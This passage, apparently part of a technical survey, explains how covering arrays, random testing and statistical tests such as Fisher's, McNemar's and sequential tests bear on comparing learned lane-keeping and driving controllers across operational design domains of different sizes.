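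In the large domain, 24 tests cover every two-way combination but leave 99.998% of the cells untested. The untested cells matter more when failures need more than two factors, and some of the software failures behind the interaction rule needed up to six. The smallest array in the 2010 tables that covers every six-way combination of the large domain has 11,197 tests, about 1% of the cells.

Each test contains exactly one combination of any given *m* factors, so *N* tests can contain at most *N*/*v*<sup>*m*</sup> of all *m*-way combinations. For the 24 tests, the limit is 37.5% of the triples, 9.4% of the four-way combinations and 2.3% of the five-way ones. This limit does not depend on the number of factors. The small domain's nine tests contain a similar share of the triples, one third, but they miss only 72 triples, while the 24 tests miss at least 4,800.

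Each pair also occurs in many more cells in the large domain. In the small domain, nine cells have fog at night, and the array tests one of them. In the large domain, 65,536 cells have fog at night, and the 24 tests include a given pair only 1.5 times on average. If the network fails on foggy nights only when the lane markings are also worn, a pairwise array may well miss the problem.

### Three ways to enlarge a domain

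A tester can enlarge a domain by adding factors, giving the factors more values or removing constraints. The effect on the array depends more on which change the tester makes than on how many cells the change adds. The table starts from the lane keeper's domain. Its last row adds the constraint from the earlier example, which rules out high speed on sharp curves.

| Domain | Cells | Pairs to cover | Smallest pairwise array | Average tests per pair |
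|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 factors, 3 values | 81 | 54 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 10 factors, 3 values | 59,049 | 405 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 4 factors, 8 values | 4,096 | 384 | 64 | 1.0 |
| 4 factors, 3 values, one pair excluded | 72 | 53 | 10 | 1.1 |

Adding factors requires few extra tests because the tester can vary a new factor within the existing tests. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives the minimum number of tests that cover every pair of values for three-valued factors as 11 for five factors, 12 for six or seven, 13 for eight or nine and 14 for ten. The number of tests also grows slowly at higher strengths, where the tests must cover combinations of more than two factors. *Existence of 3 anti-cocircular truncated Möbius planes* (Shokri, Moura and Stevens, 2025) lists an array of 511 tests that covers every four-way combination of 17 four-valued factors. That is three more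 tests than the 2010 tables give for ten factors, although the number of cells rises from about a million to 17 billion.

The minimum of *v*<sup>*t*</sup> tests rises with every added value. For pairwise coverage, four factors need 9 tests with three values each, 16 with four, 25 with five, 37 with six, 49 with seven and 64 with eight. When the factors have different numbers of values, the array needs at least as many tests as the product of the *t* largest numbers, as Colbourn notes in the survey *Combinatorial aspects of covering arrays* (2004). If the lane keeper's tester divides speed into 20 ranges, a pairwise array needs at least 60 tests, even though the other factors have only three values each.

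Splitting values into finer ones gives the tester repeated tests of the coarser conditions. For the lane keeper, splitting every value in two raises the array from nine tests to 37. "Fog at night" becomes four pairs, such as dense fog on a moonless night, so the array has at least four foggy-night tests instead of one. This helps catch a network that fails on only some foggy nights. Splitting values describes the same ODD in more detail, whereas adding snow extends it to new conditions, but both raise the number of values.

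Removing a constraint adds cells and combinations but can make the array smaller, as the first and last rows of the table show. The number of tests therefore does not reliably indicate the size of the domain.

### Random tests instead of an array

A tester could also pick cells at random with equal probability. In the small domain, a random test has fog at night with probability 1/9. Nine such tests all miss it with probability (8/9)⁹ ≈ 0.35, so the probability that at least one includes it is about 65%. The next table compares the expected coverage of random tests with the coverage of arrays of the same size. For the large domain, the table gives the upper limits calculated above for the array's coverage of triples and four-way combinations.

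| Combinations covered | Small domain: array of 9 | Small domain: 9 random tests | Large domain: array of 24 | Large domain: 24 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 100% | 65% | 100% | 79% |
| Three-way | 33% | 29% | at most 37.5% | 31% |
| Four-way | 11% | 11% | at most 9.4% | 9.0% |

A pairwise array covers pairs clearly better than the same number of random tests, but its advantage almost disappears for larger combinations. Every test contains the same number of triples, whether it comes from the array or is chosen at random, and random tests cover fewer distinct triples only when they happen to repeat some. So if a learned controller's failures mostly require three or more factors, the array is only slightly more likely to trigger them.

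In the three cases below, covering every combination with random tests takes six to seven times as many tests as a covering array. The formula for the expected number of missing combinations also gives an upper limit on the probability that any are missing. Using that limit, 60 random tests are enough for a 95% chance of full two-way coverage in the small domain and 149 in the large one, compared with arrays of nine and 24 tests. For the same chance of full four-way coverage in the large domain, 3,549 random tests are enough, compared with an array of 508.

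Most of the extra tests are needed to cover the last few combinations. In the large domain, 50 random tests cover about 96% of the pairs on average. Sarkar and Colbourn use this to build arrays in two stages, with random rows first and then one row for each combination still missing. For 54 three-valued factors at strength six, this method gives an array of at most 13,162 rows, while the best array known at the time had 17,197. *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) proves substantially lower upper bounds on the number of rows when the array may miss a small share of the combinations.

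### Paracosm's guarantee for random tests

Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, present a framework for testing driving software in simulation that relies on random tests for its discrete factors. It comes with a guarantee. For *k* on-off factors, a set of

2<sup>*t*</sup> × (*t* ln *k* − ln *δ*)

random tests contains every *t*-way combination with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. The tester chooses *δ*, the acceptable risk of a gap.

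One random test misses a given combination with probability 1 − 1/2<sup>*t*</sup>, and *N* tests all miss it with probability at most e<sup>−*N*/2<sup>*t*</sup></sup>. The formula's *t* ln *k* term makes this probability small enough to allow for the roughly *k*<sup>*t*</sup> combinations that could be missing, and its −ln *δ* term reduces the remaining risk to *δ*. With ten factors and a 5% risk of a gap, pairwise coverage takes 31 random tests and three-way coverage takes 80, while the smallest covering arrays need six and 12 tests. Doubling the number of factors adds about six random tests for pairs, so the number of random tests grows logarithmically, as the size of covering arrays does.

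The guarantee applies to factors with two values. Majumdar and colleagues encode factors with more values as several on-off factors, which raises the coverage strength they need. In a cruise-control example, the car in front has one of four colours and the road has two or four lanes. Encoding the colour takes two on-off factors and encoding the number of lanes takes one, so covering every pair of colour and number of lanes requires three-way coverage.

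For continuous factors, such as a pedestrian's walking speed, *Paracosm* measures coverage by *dispersion*, the volume of the largest empty box that the tests leave in the space of possible settings. It cannot use the share of all possible tests, because there are infinitely many. Random points tend to cluster and leave large gaps, so the framework picks continuous values from a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that spreads out evenly.

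In one experiment, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of a car controlled by a neural network. The researchers varied the pedestrian's walking speed and the car's distance at the moment of crossing. The largest rectangle containing no tests took up 9.2% of the space with 100 random tests and 4.1% with 100 Halton tests. The random tests produced collisions in 7% of runs and the Halton tests in 10%, but a difference of three collisions could easily be due to chance.

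### Road models with trillions of cells

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied these ideas at Bosch to plan test images for networks that interpret camera images. Their smallest example is a child crossing the road in front of a car at an intersection. Ten factors, including time of day, street condition and the pedestrian's contrast with the background, give 11,520 cells. A rule that wet or icy streets always reflect light removes 2,304 cells but only two of the 323 pairs. PICT, the array generator they used, covered the remaining 321 pairs with 21 tests. Any array needs at least 20, because each of the five street conditions must appear with each of the four times of day. Three-way coverage took 73 tests and six-way coverage took 1,224.

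They also drew random tests to imitate unplanned data collection. Over 100 repetitions, 21 random tests missed about 28.5 pairs on average and 50 missed about 3.2, while 100 usually missed none. The formula for the expected number of missing combinations gives nearly the same figures for this model, about 30 and 3.2. Pairs between factors with many values are the most likely to be missing. Ordinary driving would probably miss more pairs than these random tests, because it does not give rare conditions the same chance as common ones.

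The larger models describe roads and lanes by features such as shape, gradient, width and type of lane marking.

| Model | Factors | Cells | Pairs | Pairwise tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 7 | 272,160 | 1,185 | 185 |
| Lane | 8 | 6.8 million | 1,789 | 210 |
| Road and lane | 15 | 1.8 trillion | 6,604 | 420 |
| Road, lane and friction | 16 | 7.4 trillion | 7,088 | 420 |

Adding road friction, with four values, quadrupled the number of cells but required no extra tests. This was possible only because PICT rebuilt the array from scratch. In practice, a team would want to keep its existing tests. With all 420 existing tests set to normal friction, covering the other three values took 63 new tests. When Gladisch and colleagues instead assigned friction values to the 420 tests at random, nine of ten attempts needed no new tests and the tenth needed one. A team may therefore save work later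 by varying conditions it does not yet consider important.

They then measured the coverage of Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, using 34 on-off factors that each record whether a type of object, such as a bus or a tunnel, appears in the image. The 2,307 training images contained 89.8% of the 2,244 possible pairs of factor values, and the 464 validation images contained 82.9%. PICT covered all the pairs from scratch with 13 tests, and the formula for on-off factors shows that eight would be enough. Collecting many images therefore does not guarantee full pairwise coverage.

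However, part of the gap has little to do with traffic. Three labels had the same value in every training image: the recording car itself, the area outside the region of interest, and licence plates. Because these labels never varied, they account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs. A tester should therefore check which combinations are missing before collecting more data to raise the percentage.

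These experiments show that pairwise coverage of a very large domain is practical. Gladisch and colleagues did not run a network on the resulting test sets, so the experiments are not evidence that this coverage exposes more errors.

### Measuring coverage in industry

Nuro, a US developer of self-driving technology, treats scenario coverage as part of validating its operational design domain (ODD). *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) gives an example of a synthetic scene generated from a written description to fill a gap in coverage. Generating a scene is quicker than waiting for it to occur on the road, but the team can only find gaps in conditions that someone has already listed.

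A single coverage percentage can also hide how many combinations are missing. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulated driving, takes a weighted average of the share of single values and the share of pairs that the tests contain. In the large domain, four tests can include all 40 values but only a quarter of the pairs. With equal weights, they would score 62.5%. The score is more informative if the tester reports its two parts separately.

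*WM-Cov* also counts the car's behaviour and the type of failure as dimensions to cover, because failures often arise from a combination of context and behaviour. This helps find varied failures but complicates comparisons between controllers. A controller that rarely fails will leave some failure categories empty, so it may get a lower coverage score than a worse controller in the same scenarios.

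### What domain size means for comparing controllers

In a small domain, a tester can run two controllers in every cell and so cover every combination of the listed factors. The lane keeper's domain has only 81 cells, so any test beyond one per cell has to be another concrete drive in a cell already tested. Repeated tests help the tester compare conditions directly, as another *Paracosm* experiment shows. Majumdar and colleagues tested a network that marks the road in camera images, using three on-off factors, which give eight cells. They ran 100 random tests, with 10 to 16 in each cell. The network recognised 69% to 83% of the road's pixels at noon but only 51% to 60% in the evening.

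A large domain allows a practically unlimited number of different tests, but the tester can run only a tiny fraction of them. On average, about 32 of the 508 tests in the strength-four array have fog at night, enough for a rough comparison of two controllers in those conditions. The tests contain each four-way combination only about twice and miss at least half of the five-way combinations and 88% of the six-way ones. Whether 508 tests are enough to show that one controller is better depends on how often the two controllers fail, which coverage does not measure.

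## How many tests does it take to show that one controller is better?

The number of tests needed depends on how often the controllers fail and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Nine tests can detect only a very large difference. Distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 tests per controller, and distinguishing 10% from 11% takes almost 15,000. Showing that one training method is better also requires training several controllers with each method.

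### What nine tests can show

Suppose a tester runs two lane-keeping networks, A and B, through the nine-row array. A passes every test and B fails some. Two equally good networks can produce such a result by luck, so the tester calculates the p-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large. The tester declares a difference if the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%. This limit, called the *significance level*, is the chance of declaring a difference where none exists.

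Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value for two separate sets of drives. Suppose B fails four of its nine tests and A fails none of its nine. If the networks were equally good, the four failures could be any four of the 18 drives with equal probability. There are 3,060 ways to pick four drives, and 126 of them pick only B's, a chance of 4.1%. All four failures could just as easily have been A's, so a two-sided test doubles this to 8.2%, which is above the limit. With five failures the p-value is 2.9%. B therefore has to fail at least five of the nine tests before it differs significantly from a network that fails none.

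*Power* is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If A never fails and B fails on 30% of drives, B has only a 10% chance of failing at least five of nine tests, the number needed to detect the difference. Power reaches the usual target of 80% only if B fails on about 64% of drives, a rate so high that a statistical test is hardly needed.

### How many tests a given difference needs

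For larger numbers of tests, a standard formula gives the number that each controller needs. It assumes that every test is an independent random draw. If the failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their average is *p̄*, then

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. For failure rates of 10% and 20%, the numerator is about 1.99 and the denominator is 0.01, so each controller needs 199 tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, gives about 356 trials per controller for success rates of 60% and 70%, and the formula gives the same number. This is more than 199, although the gap is also ten points, because outcomes vary more when the rates are closer to 50%.

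| Failure rates | Tests per controller |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 32 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,841 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,750 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,320 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tests needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The last two rows show that when both failure rates are ten times lower, the tester needs ten times as many tests to see enough failures, even though one controller still fails twice as often as the other.

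By the same formula, if the rows of the 508-test array for the large domain behaved like random draws, we could distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of about 16% by running all 508 tests on each controller. With the 24-test pairwise array, the higher rate would have to be roughly 45%.

A graded score can reduce the number of tests needed, because it records how well each drive went, not only whether it passed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of learned control for robot hands, reports a gap that took 80 pass/fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. The robustness value could serve as such a score for the lane keeper, but it measures something slightly different from the pass rate. A network that stays closer to the lane centre on average may still leave the lane more often.

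### Running both controllers on the same tests

The tester can also run both networks on identical drives and compare them drive by drive. Drives that both networks pass or both fail do not help to show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the *discordant pairs*, the drives on which exactly one network fails. If the networks are equally good, each discordant pair is like a coin toss. With *n* discordant pairs, of which the smaller group has *k*, the exact two-sided p-value is

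2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

If only B fails in every discordant pair, *k* is 0 and the p-value is 2/2<sup>*n*</sup>. Five discordant pairs give 6.25% and six give 3.1%. The exact test therefore needs at least six rows on which only B fails to give a p-value below 5%, even when there are no rows on which only A fails.

In the earlier example, where B fails five tests and A none, Fisher's test finds a significant difference but the exact McNemar test does not. Fisher's test ignores pairing. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, explains this with an example in which the same patients had two kinds of scan. If A and B were tested on identical drives, the results are paired and McNemar's test is the right one.

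The exact version is stricter than necessary, though. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that its false-alarm rate was barely above 3%, even with 100 pairs. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value. Five discordant pairs in one direction then give 3.1%, so five rows are enough. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate isn't formally guaranteed to stay below 5%, but it did in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. The tester should choose the version before seeing the results.

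In larger experiments, the benefit of pairing depends on how often the controllers disagree. If *D* is the share of drives on which exactly one fails and *d* is the difference between the failure rates, the number of pairs needed is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √*D* + 0.84 √(*D* − *d*²)]² / *d*².

Suppose network A fails on 10% of drives and network B fails on 20%. If their failures are unrelated, they disagree on 26% of drives and the tester needs 202 pairs, so pairing saves nothing. If A fails only on drives that B also fails, they disagree on 10% and the tester needs 77 pairs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 matched pairs for a 20-point difference, which is consistent with a disagreement rate of about 30%.

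Networks trained on similar images probably perform poorly in similar conditions, so pairing their tests will usually help. Both networks should drive the same stretch of road with the same fog density, starting position and simulator settings. The match is still imperfect because each network's steering affects what its camera records next.

### Why the rows of an array are not random draws

A generator chooses the rows of a covering array together, so that they repeat as few combinations as possible. The rows are not independent, so a standard confidence interval (the range of failure rates compatible with the results) can be much too wide or simply wrong.

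Suppose B fails on every foggy-night drive and on no others, so it fails in one ninth of the 81 cells. The nine-row array always contains exactly one foggy night, so testing always gives one failure in nine, which is the true failure rate. The textbook 95% interval for one failure in nine still runs from 0.3% to 48%.

Suppose B fails only on the nine combinations of weather, lighting and curvature in the array. It fails all nine tests, and the textbook interval puts its failure rate at 66% or more. But there are 27 possible combinations, so its true failure rate across all of them is 33%.

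Randomising the array prevents the second error from recurring in every experiment. *A multivariate central limit theorem for randomized orthogonal array sampling designs* (Loh, 2007) analyses a method that shuffles the values of each factor at random. In the weather column, for example, every "clear" might become "fog", every "fog" might become "rain" and every "rain" might become "clear". The method then picks a random point within each cell, which for the lane keeper means a random concrete drive. The new array still covers every pair, and each row is equally likely to land in any cell. On average, the measured failure rate equals the true rate across the domain with all cells weighted equally. Constraints complicate this, because shuffling can produce impossible rows.

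Loh's results apply to orthogonal arrays, in which every combination appears equally often. The nine-row array is orthogonal, but most covering arrays are not. As the number of values per factor grows, the average over an orthogonal array varies no more than the average over the same number of random tests, and it varies far less if single factors and pairs of factors largely determine the outcome.

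With only three values per factor, the advantage is not guaranteed. In the nine-row array, the effects of single factors and pairs cancel out completely, but effects that require a specific combination of three factors add 2.25 times as much variance as they would in nine random cells. Randomisation therefore removes the bias but does not make the textbook interval correct.

Tests within an array may be dependent, so a simple remedy is to generate several independently randomised arrays and treat each array's failure rate as one observation. The variation between these rates shows how precise their average is, whatever form the dependence takes.

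Running several concrete drives per row also makes an intermittent failure easier to catch. For the network that leaves its lane on three in ten foggy-night drives, running five drives instead of one cuts the chance of missing the problem from 70% to 17%. However, all five would have the row's gentle curve and low speed. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) studies arrays that cover each combination several times. Such an array can test fog at night with other curves and speeds too, which is usually a better use of the extra drives.

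McNemar's test is less affected by the choice of rows. If two networks are equally likely to fail on each row, every discordant pair (a row where only one network fails) is equally likely to favor either network, however the generator chose the rows. The test can therefore show that the networks differ on a fixed array, but estimating the difference across the whole domain still requires random sampling.

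### Conditions, repeated runs and training seeds

A controller's results vary between conditions and between repeated runs of the same condition. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes of variation between repeated runs in simulators, including fluctuations in the network's computing time and delays in messages between programs. It notes that such delays can change the outcome of an identical test. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of the simulated tests had inconsistent outcomes, and the researchers discarded them. Discarding them is reasonable when building a dataset, but a comparison of failure rates should include them because their failures count toward the rate.

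The *training seed*, the random starting point of a training run, is a third source of variation. The same method with a different seed produces a different controller, which may be better or worse.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured all three sources in a small grid world where an agent had to find and pick up a red ball. The study trained a network with memory and a smaller one without memory on 30 seeds each. It then tested every trained network on 64 maps and repeated those tests three times. With *s* seeds, *m* maps and *r* runs per map, the variance of a method's average success rate is

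*V*<sub>seed</sub>/*s* + *V*<sub>seed×map</sub>/(*s* × *m*) + *V*<sub>run</sub>/(*s* × *m* × *r*).

The first term covers differences between seeds, the second covers maps that are easier for some seeds than for others, and the third covers differences between repeated runs. Some maps are harder for every network, but this cancels out when both methods use the same maps.

For the network without memory, the three variances were 0.0032, 0.0184 and 0.1313. With these variances, if a tester runs 2,000 tests on one trained network, each on a different map, the standard deviation of the average is 5.7 percentage points. If the tester instead trains ten networks and runs 200 of the tests on each, it falls to 2.0 points. Even an unlimited number of tests on one network would leave it at 5.7 points, because only more seeds reduce the first term. Thousands of tests on one controller therefore measure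 that controller precisely, but a claim about the method also needs other training runs.

The next table uses the same variances to estimate how many networks a tester must train per method to detect a ten-point difference with 80% power. The estimates assume that both methods' results vary as much as those of the network without memory and that the two methods' training runs are independent.

| Tests per trained network | Trained networks per method |
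|---|---|
| 9 | 32 |
| 90 | 8 |
| 900 | 6 |

Increasing the number of tests from nine to 90 greatly reduces the number of training runs needed, but increasing it from 90 to 900 saves only two runs per method. For the actual comparison between the two networks, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that each method needs three seeds to detect a 20-point gap, 11 to detect a ten-point gap and 43 to detect a five-point gap. Repeating each evaluation three times lowered the last number only to 36.

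The number of tests needed also depends on how a study summarises its results. Reveron-Fonseca classified each training run by whether the network had "acquired" the task, using a threshold on its success rate during training. Replaying the saved networks changed this classification for eight of the 30 networks with memory. Detecting a ten-point difference in the share of successful runs would take 93 seeds.

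Many studies use only three seeds. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds were too few to rank the methods reliably. *MOVER*, a driving study, also used three seeds, each tested on 220 simulated routes. The 2026 study made its comparison more precise by pairing the simulator conditions across methods. But if a tester counts only which method wins on each seed, three wins out of three give a p-value of 25%. As with the discordant rows, getting below 5% takes six wins out of six. A test that also uses the size of each difference can reach significance with three seeds, but it requires an assumption about how the differences are distributed.

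How much the seed matters varies widely between systems. *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026) retrained a controller on five seeds and tested each version from ten starting positions. The averages differed by up to 19.4 points between starting positions and 1.3 points between seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared training recipes for a robot arm. Two recipes showed no clear differences between seeds, but in another the seed appeared to determine how readily the arm started moving.

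Repeated runs can differ even when the tester fixes every random setting. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated 50 robot controllers three times each, using the same episodes and random settings every time. A controller's best and worst success rates typically differed by 1.4 points, and in one case by 4.1. These figures may not apply to other projects, so a tester needs a pilot experiment to measure the variation.

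### Many comparisons and early stopping

A 5% significance level applies to a single comparison. Suppose a tester compares two lane keepers on each of the 54 pairs of factor values to find conditions in which one is worse. Even if the two are equally good, the tester should expect two or three false alarms at that level. The same problem arises when a team tests ten networks and reports only the largest of the 45 differences between them.

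Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. With ten comparisons, the tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. The correction requires more tests. At a significance level of 0.5%, telling 10% from 20% takes 338 tests per controller instead of 199.

Checking the results repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester finds no significant difference after 50 trials, then runs ten more and checks again, the second check is another chance for a false alarm. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated a standard statistical test applied after every trial and found that it exceeded the intended false-alarm rate. Their alternative, STEP, spreads the permitted risk of a false alarm over a maximum number of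 trials fixed in advance, so the tester can check after every trial and stop early.

In one robot experiment, two versions of a towel-folding controller had success rates of 56% and 92%. STEP detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials per version, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed, although the researchers had run 50. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such sequential tests to graded scores.

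### When the tests find no difference

Snyder and colleagues also compared two controllers that succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each. STEP reached no decision. The textbook formula gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 4 points in favour of the first controller to 20 points in favour of the second. The result is consistent with the two being equally good, but also with the second being much better.

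A perfect score on a small number of tests is just as ambiguous. *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2% for the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. By the same calculation, nine passes in nine tests are compatible with any failure rate up to 34%, so both lane keepers could pass all nine tests and still have very different failure rates.

To show that two controllers are about equally good, the tester must choose a margin and show that the difference between their failure rates lies within it. If both fail on 10% of drives, the tester needs about 617 tests per controller to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than five percentage points.

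A small p-value can be misleading when observations depend on each other. *MOVER* compared two driving models that had 18 and 29 predicted collisions among 15,357 observations. Treating the collisions as independent gave a p-value of 14%, but several of them could have come from the same driving scene, so the evidence for a difference was even weaker. The large number of observations did not help much because the comparison depended on only 47 collisions.

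A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter. In a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca gave a network without memory the current time step and found that the network with memory was still 3.3 points better. The corrected p-value was 4.1%, but Reveron-Fonseca had decided in advance to require a gap of at least 15 points, and so rejected the claim that memory gives a large advantage.

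### A stopping rule of 9,326 tests

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, propose a rule for deciding when a tester has run enough tests. In their example, checking a developer's claim that a system fails 5% of the time, with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, requires at least 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. The rule tests one system against a limit rather than comparing two systems. It uses a significance level of 20%, not the usual 5%, and a power of 80%.

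The two numbers fit together, since 5.5% of 9,326 is 512.9. The number of tests is harder to reproduce. Wiesbrock's 2026 report gives a formula for telling a failure rate *p* from a limit *p*₀:

*n* ≥ [*z*<sub>1−*α*</sub> √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*<sub>1−*β*</sub> √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]² / (*p* − *p*₀)².

Here *α* is the significance level, 1 − *β* is the power, and each *z* is the matching value from the normal distribution. With *p* = 5%, *p*₀ = 5.5% and both *α* and *β* at 20%, both *z* values are 0.84 and the formula gives about 5,630 tests. For a two-sided test at the same significance level, the first *z* becomes 1.28 and the result is about 8,880. Swapping *p* and *p*₀ raises this to about 9,050. The published figure of 9,326 is close to both two-sided results but matches neither exactly.

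A bigger problem with the limit of 513 failures is that a system with a 5.5% failure rate will pass about half the time, because 513 is almost exactly the number of failures to expect from it. A system that fails 5% of the time will pass in almost 99% of cases. To reject the 5.5% system with 80% probability, the tester would have to lower the limit to about 494 failures, which would wrongly reject about 9% of systems that fail 5% of the time.

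The calculation also covers only one cell, which Wiesbrock and Großmann call a "partition". Applying it separately to all 81 cells of the lane keeper's domain would take more than 750,000 tests. They recognise that this is excessive and recommend *stratified sampling*, which divides the tests among the cells and combines the results. They give more tests to cells that occur more often and whose outcomes vary more.

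Their allocation formula uses the variance of the outcomes, while the standard Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For two equally common cells with failure rates of 50% and 2%, the standard formula gives the first cell about 3.6 times as many tests as the second, while theirs gives it almost 13 times as many.

Comparing two controllers takes more tests than checking one against a known limit, because both failure rates are uncertain. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 5.5% one takes about 31,200 tests per controller at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

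### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory asks how many examples a program needs to learn an accurate rule. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, use one of its results to estimate when more random tests will stop reaching new code. The bound is

*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)),

where *m* is the number of tests, |*H*| is the number of possible rules, *ε* is the permitted error and *δ* is the permitted chance of exceeding it. In their application, a rule states for each piece of code whether every test runs it, no test runs it or neither is true. A program with 30 pieces therefore has 3³⁰ possible rules. With *ε* and *δ* both at 10%, the bound is 353 tests.

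In a test of the bound on 2,400 simulated drives of TCP, a learned driving system, random samples of the size given by the bound covered practically the same code as all 2,400 drives. Measures of code coverage, including this one, give little information about how often a neural network fails.

The same inequality can give an upper bound on a controller's failure rate if the "rules" are the candidate controllers. If a single lane keeper passes 60 random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%. If the tester tries 20 networks and picks one that passes everything, each network needs 120 tests for the same confidence, because one of 20 is more likely to pass by luck.

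For controllers that sometimes fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar bound. To measure the failure rates of |*H*| controllers to within *ε*, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* that every measurement is this accurate, the tester needs

*m* ≥ ln(2|*H*|/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

tests per controller. For two controllers, an error of five points and a 5% risk, this is 877 tests. For 20 controllers it is 1,337, so the number grows slowly with the number of candidates. The bound holds for any failure rates, which makes it safe but wasteful. The standard formula needs only 199 tests to tell 10% from 20% because it uses those rates and accepts a 20% chance of missing the difference.

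Both bounds require tests to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Walkinshaw and colleagues point out that their guarantee fails if the tester uses earlier results to choose later tests. A search that moves towards near-failures breaks the independence requirement, and so does a covering array whose generator chooses each row to cover combinations that earlier rows missed.

### A plan for comparing two controllers

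Suppose a team wants to know whether lane keeper A fails less often than lane keeper B and considers ten percentage points the smallest difference that matters. The following plan uses the nine-row array but includes enough tests to detect a difference of that size.

1. Before running anything, the team writes down the oracle, the significance level of 5%, the method of analysis and the treatment of simulator crashes. It also chooses how to weight the conditions. Here all 81 cells count equally, so the result will not describe ordinary traffic.
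2. The team generates 23 independently randomised versions of the array, which makes 207 tests, and draws a new concrete drive at random for each row. If the failure rates are about 10% and 20%, roughly 202 pairs are enough even when the two networks' failures are unrelated. Nobody uses these drives for training or tuning.
3. Both networks drive all 207 tests under the same settings, which takes 414 simulator runs. The team keeps every valid result, including those that would change in a repeat.
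4. For each of the 23 arrays, the team subtracts A's failures from B's. It then calculates the average difference and a 95% interval from the spread of these 23 numbers. It does this once, after all the runs, unless it chose a sequential test in advance.

Suppose A fails 21 tests and B fails 41, a difference of 9.7 percentage points. If the 23 differences have a standard deviation of 1.3 failures, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 16 points. The team can conclude that A is better than B under these conditions, but not that the difference is at least ten points.

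If the claim is about the training methods behind A and B, the team needs more controllers. It could reasonably start with ten networks per method and test each on the same ten randomised arrays, or 1,800 drives in total. The grid-world variances suggested eight networks per method at 90 tests each, and the other two allow for error in estimating the variation from so few training runs. A pilot with a few seeds would show whether the lane keepers vary more than the grid-world networks did. The team then calculates one failure rate per network and compares the ten rates from each method, because the 900 drives per method come from only ten training runs.

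## Have combinatorial tests told better controllers from worse ones?

There is almost no direct evidence that combinatorial tests have told better controllers from worse ones. A direct experiment would take controllers known to differ in quality, such as lane keepers trained on more or less data, run them on the same covering array, and check whether the failure counts ranked them correctly. No published study seems to have done this with learned controllers, let alone in ODDs of different sizes. The nearest studies compared three steering networks on altered photographs, introduced 50 different faults into a cruise control, and tested 20 game-playing agents that were about equally good.

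Research on combinatorial tests for machine learning has mostly had aims other than comparing controllers. The workshop on combinatorial testing at ICST (2025), a software-testing conference, had papers on training data, fairness and the robustness of language models, but none of its paper titles mentions comparing controllers. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (2026) reviews tests of systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The review found that research concentrates on single agents, robustness and safety.

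Ontology-based testing may be getting closer to telling better controllers from worse ones. *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions*, by Li, Tao and Wotawa, starts from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a car's environment and how they relate, and converts it into combinatorial tests for a simulator. The programme of CISOSE, a computing conference, lists a paper by Nayab Shahzad and Franz Wotawa for 29 July 2026 that applies ontology-based testing to reinforcement learning. An ontology helps a tester choose the factors and values, but the resulting array may still not rank controllers correctly.

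### Three steering networks on altered photographs

*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to comparing learned controllers on a covering array. It tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo, three networks from a competition held by the online school Udacity, which predict a steering angle from camera images. The images were recorded, so a steering error could not affect the next image.

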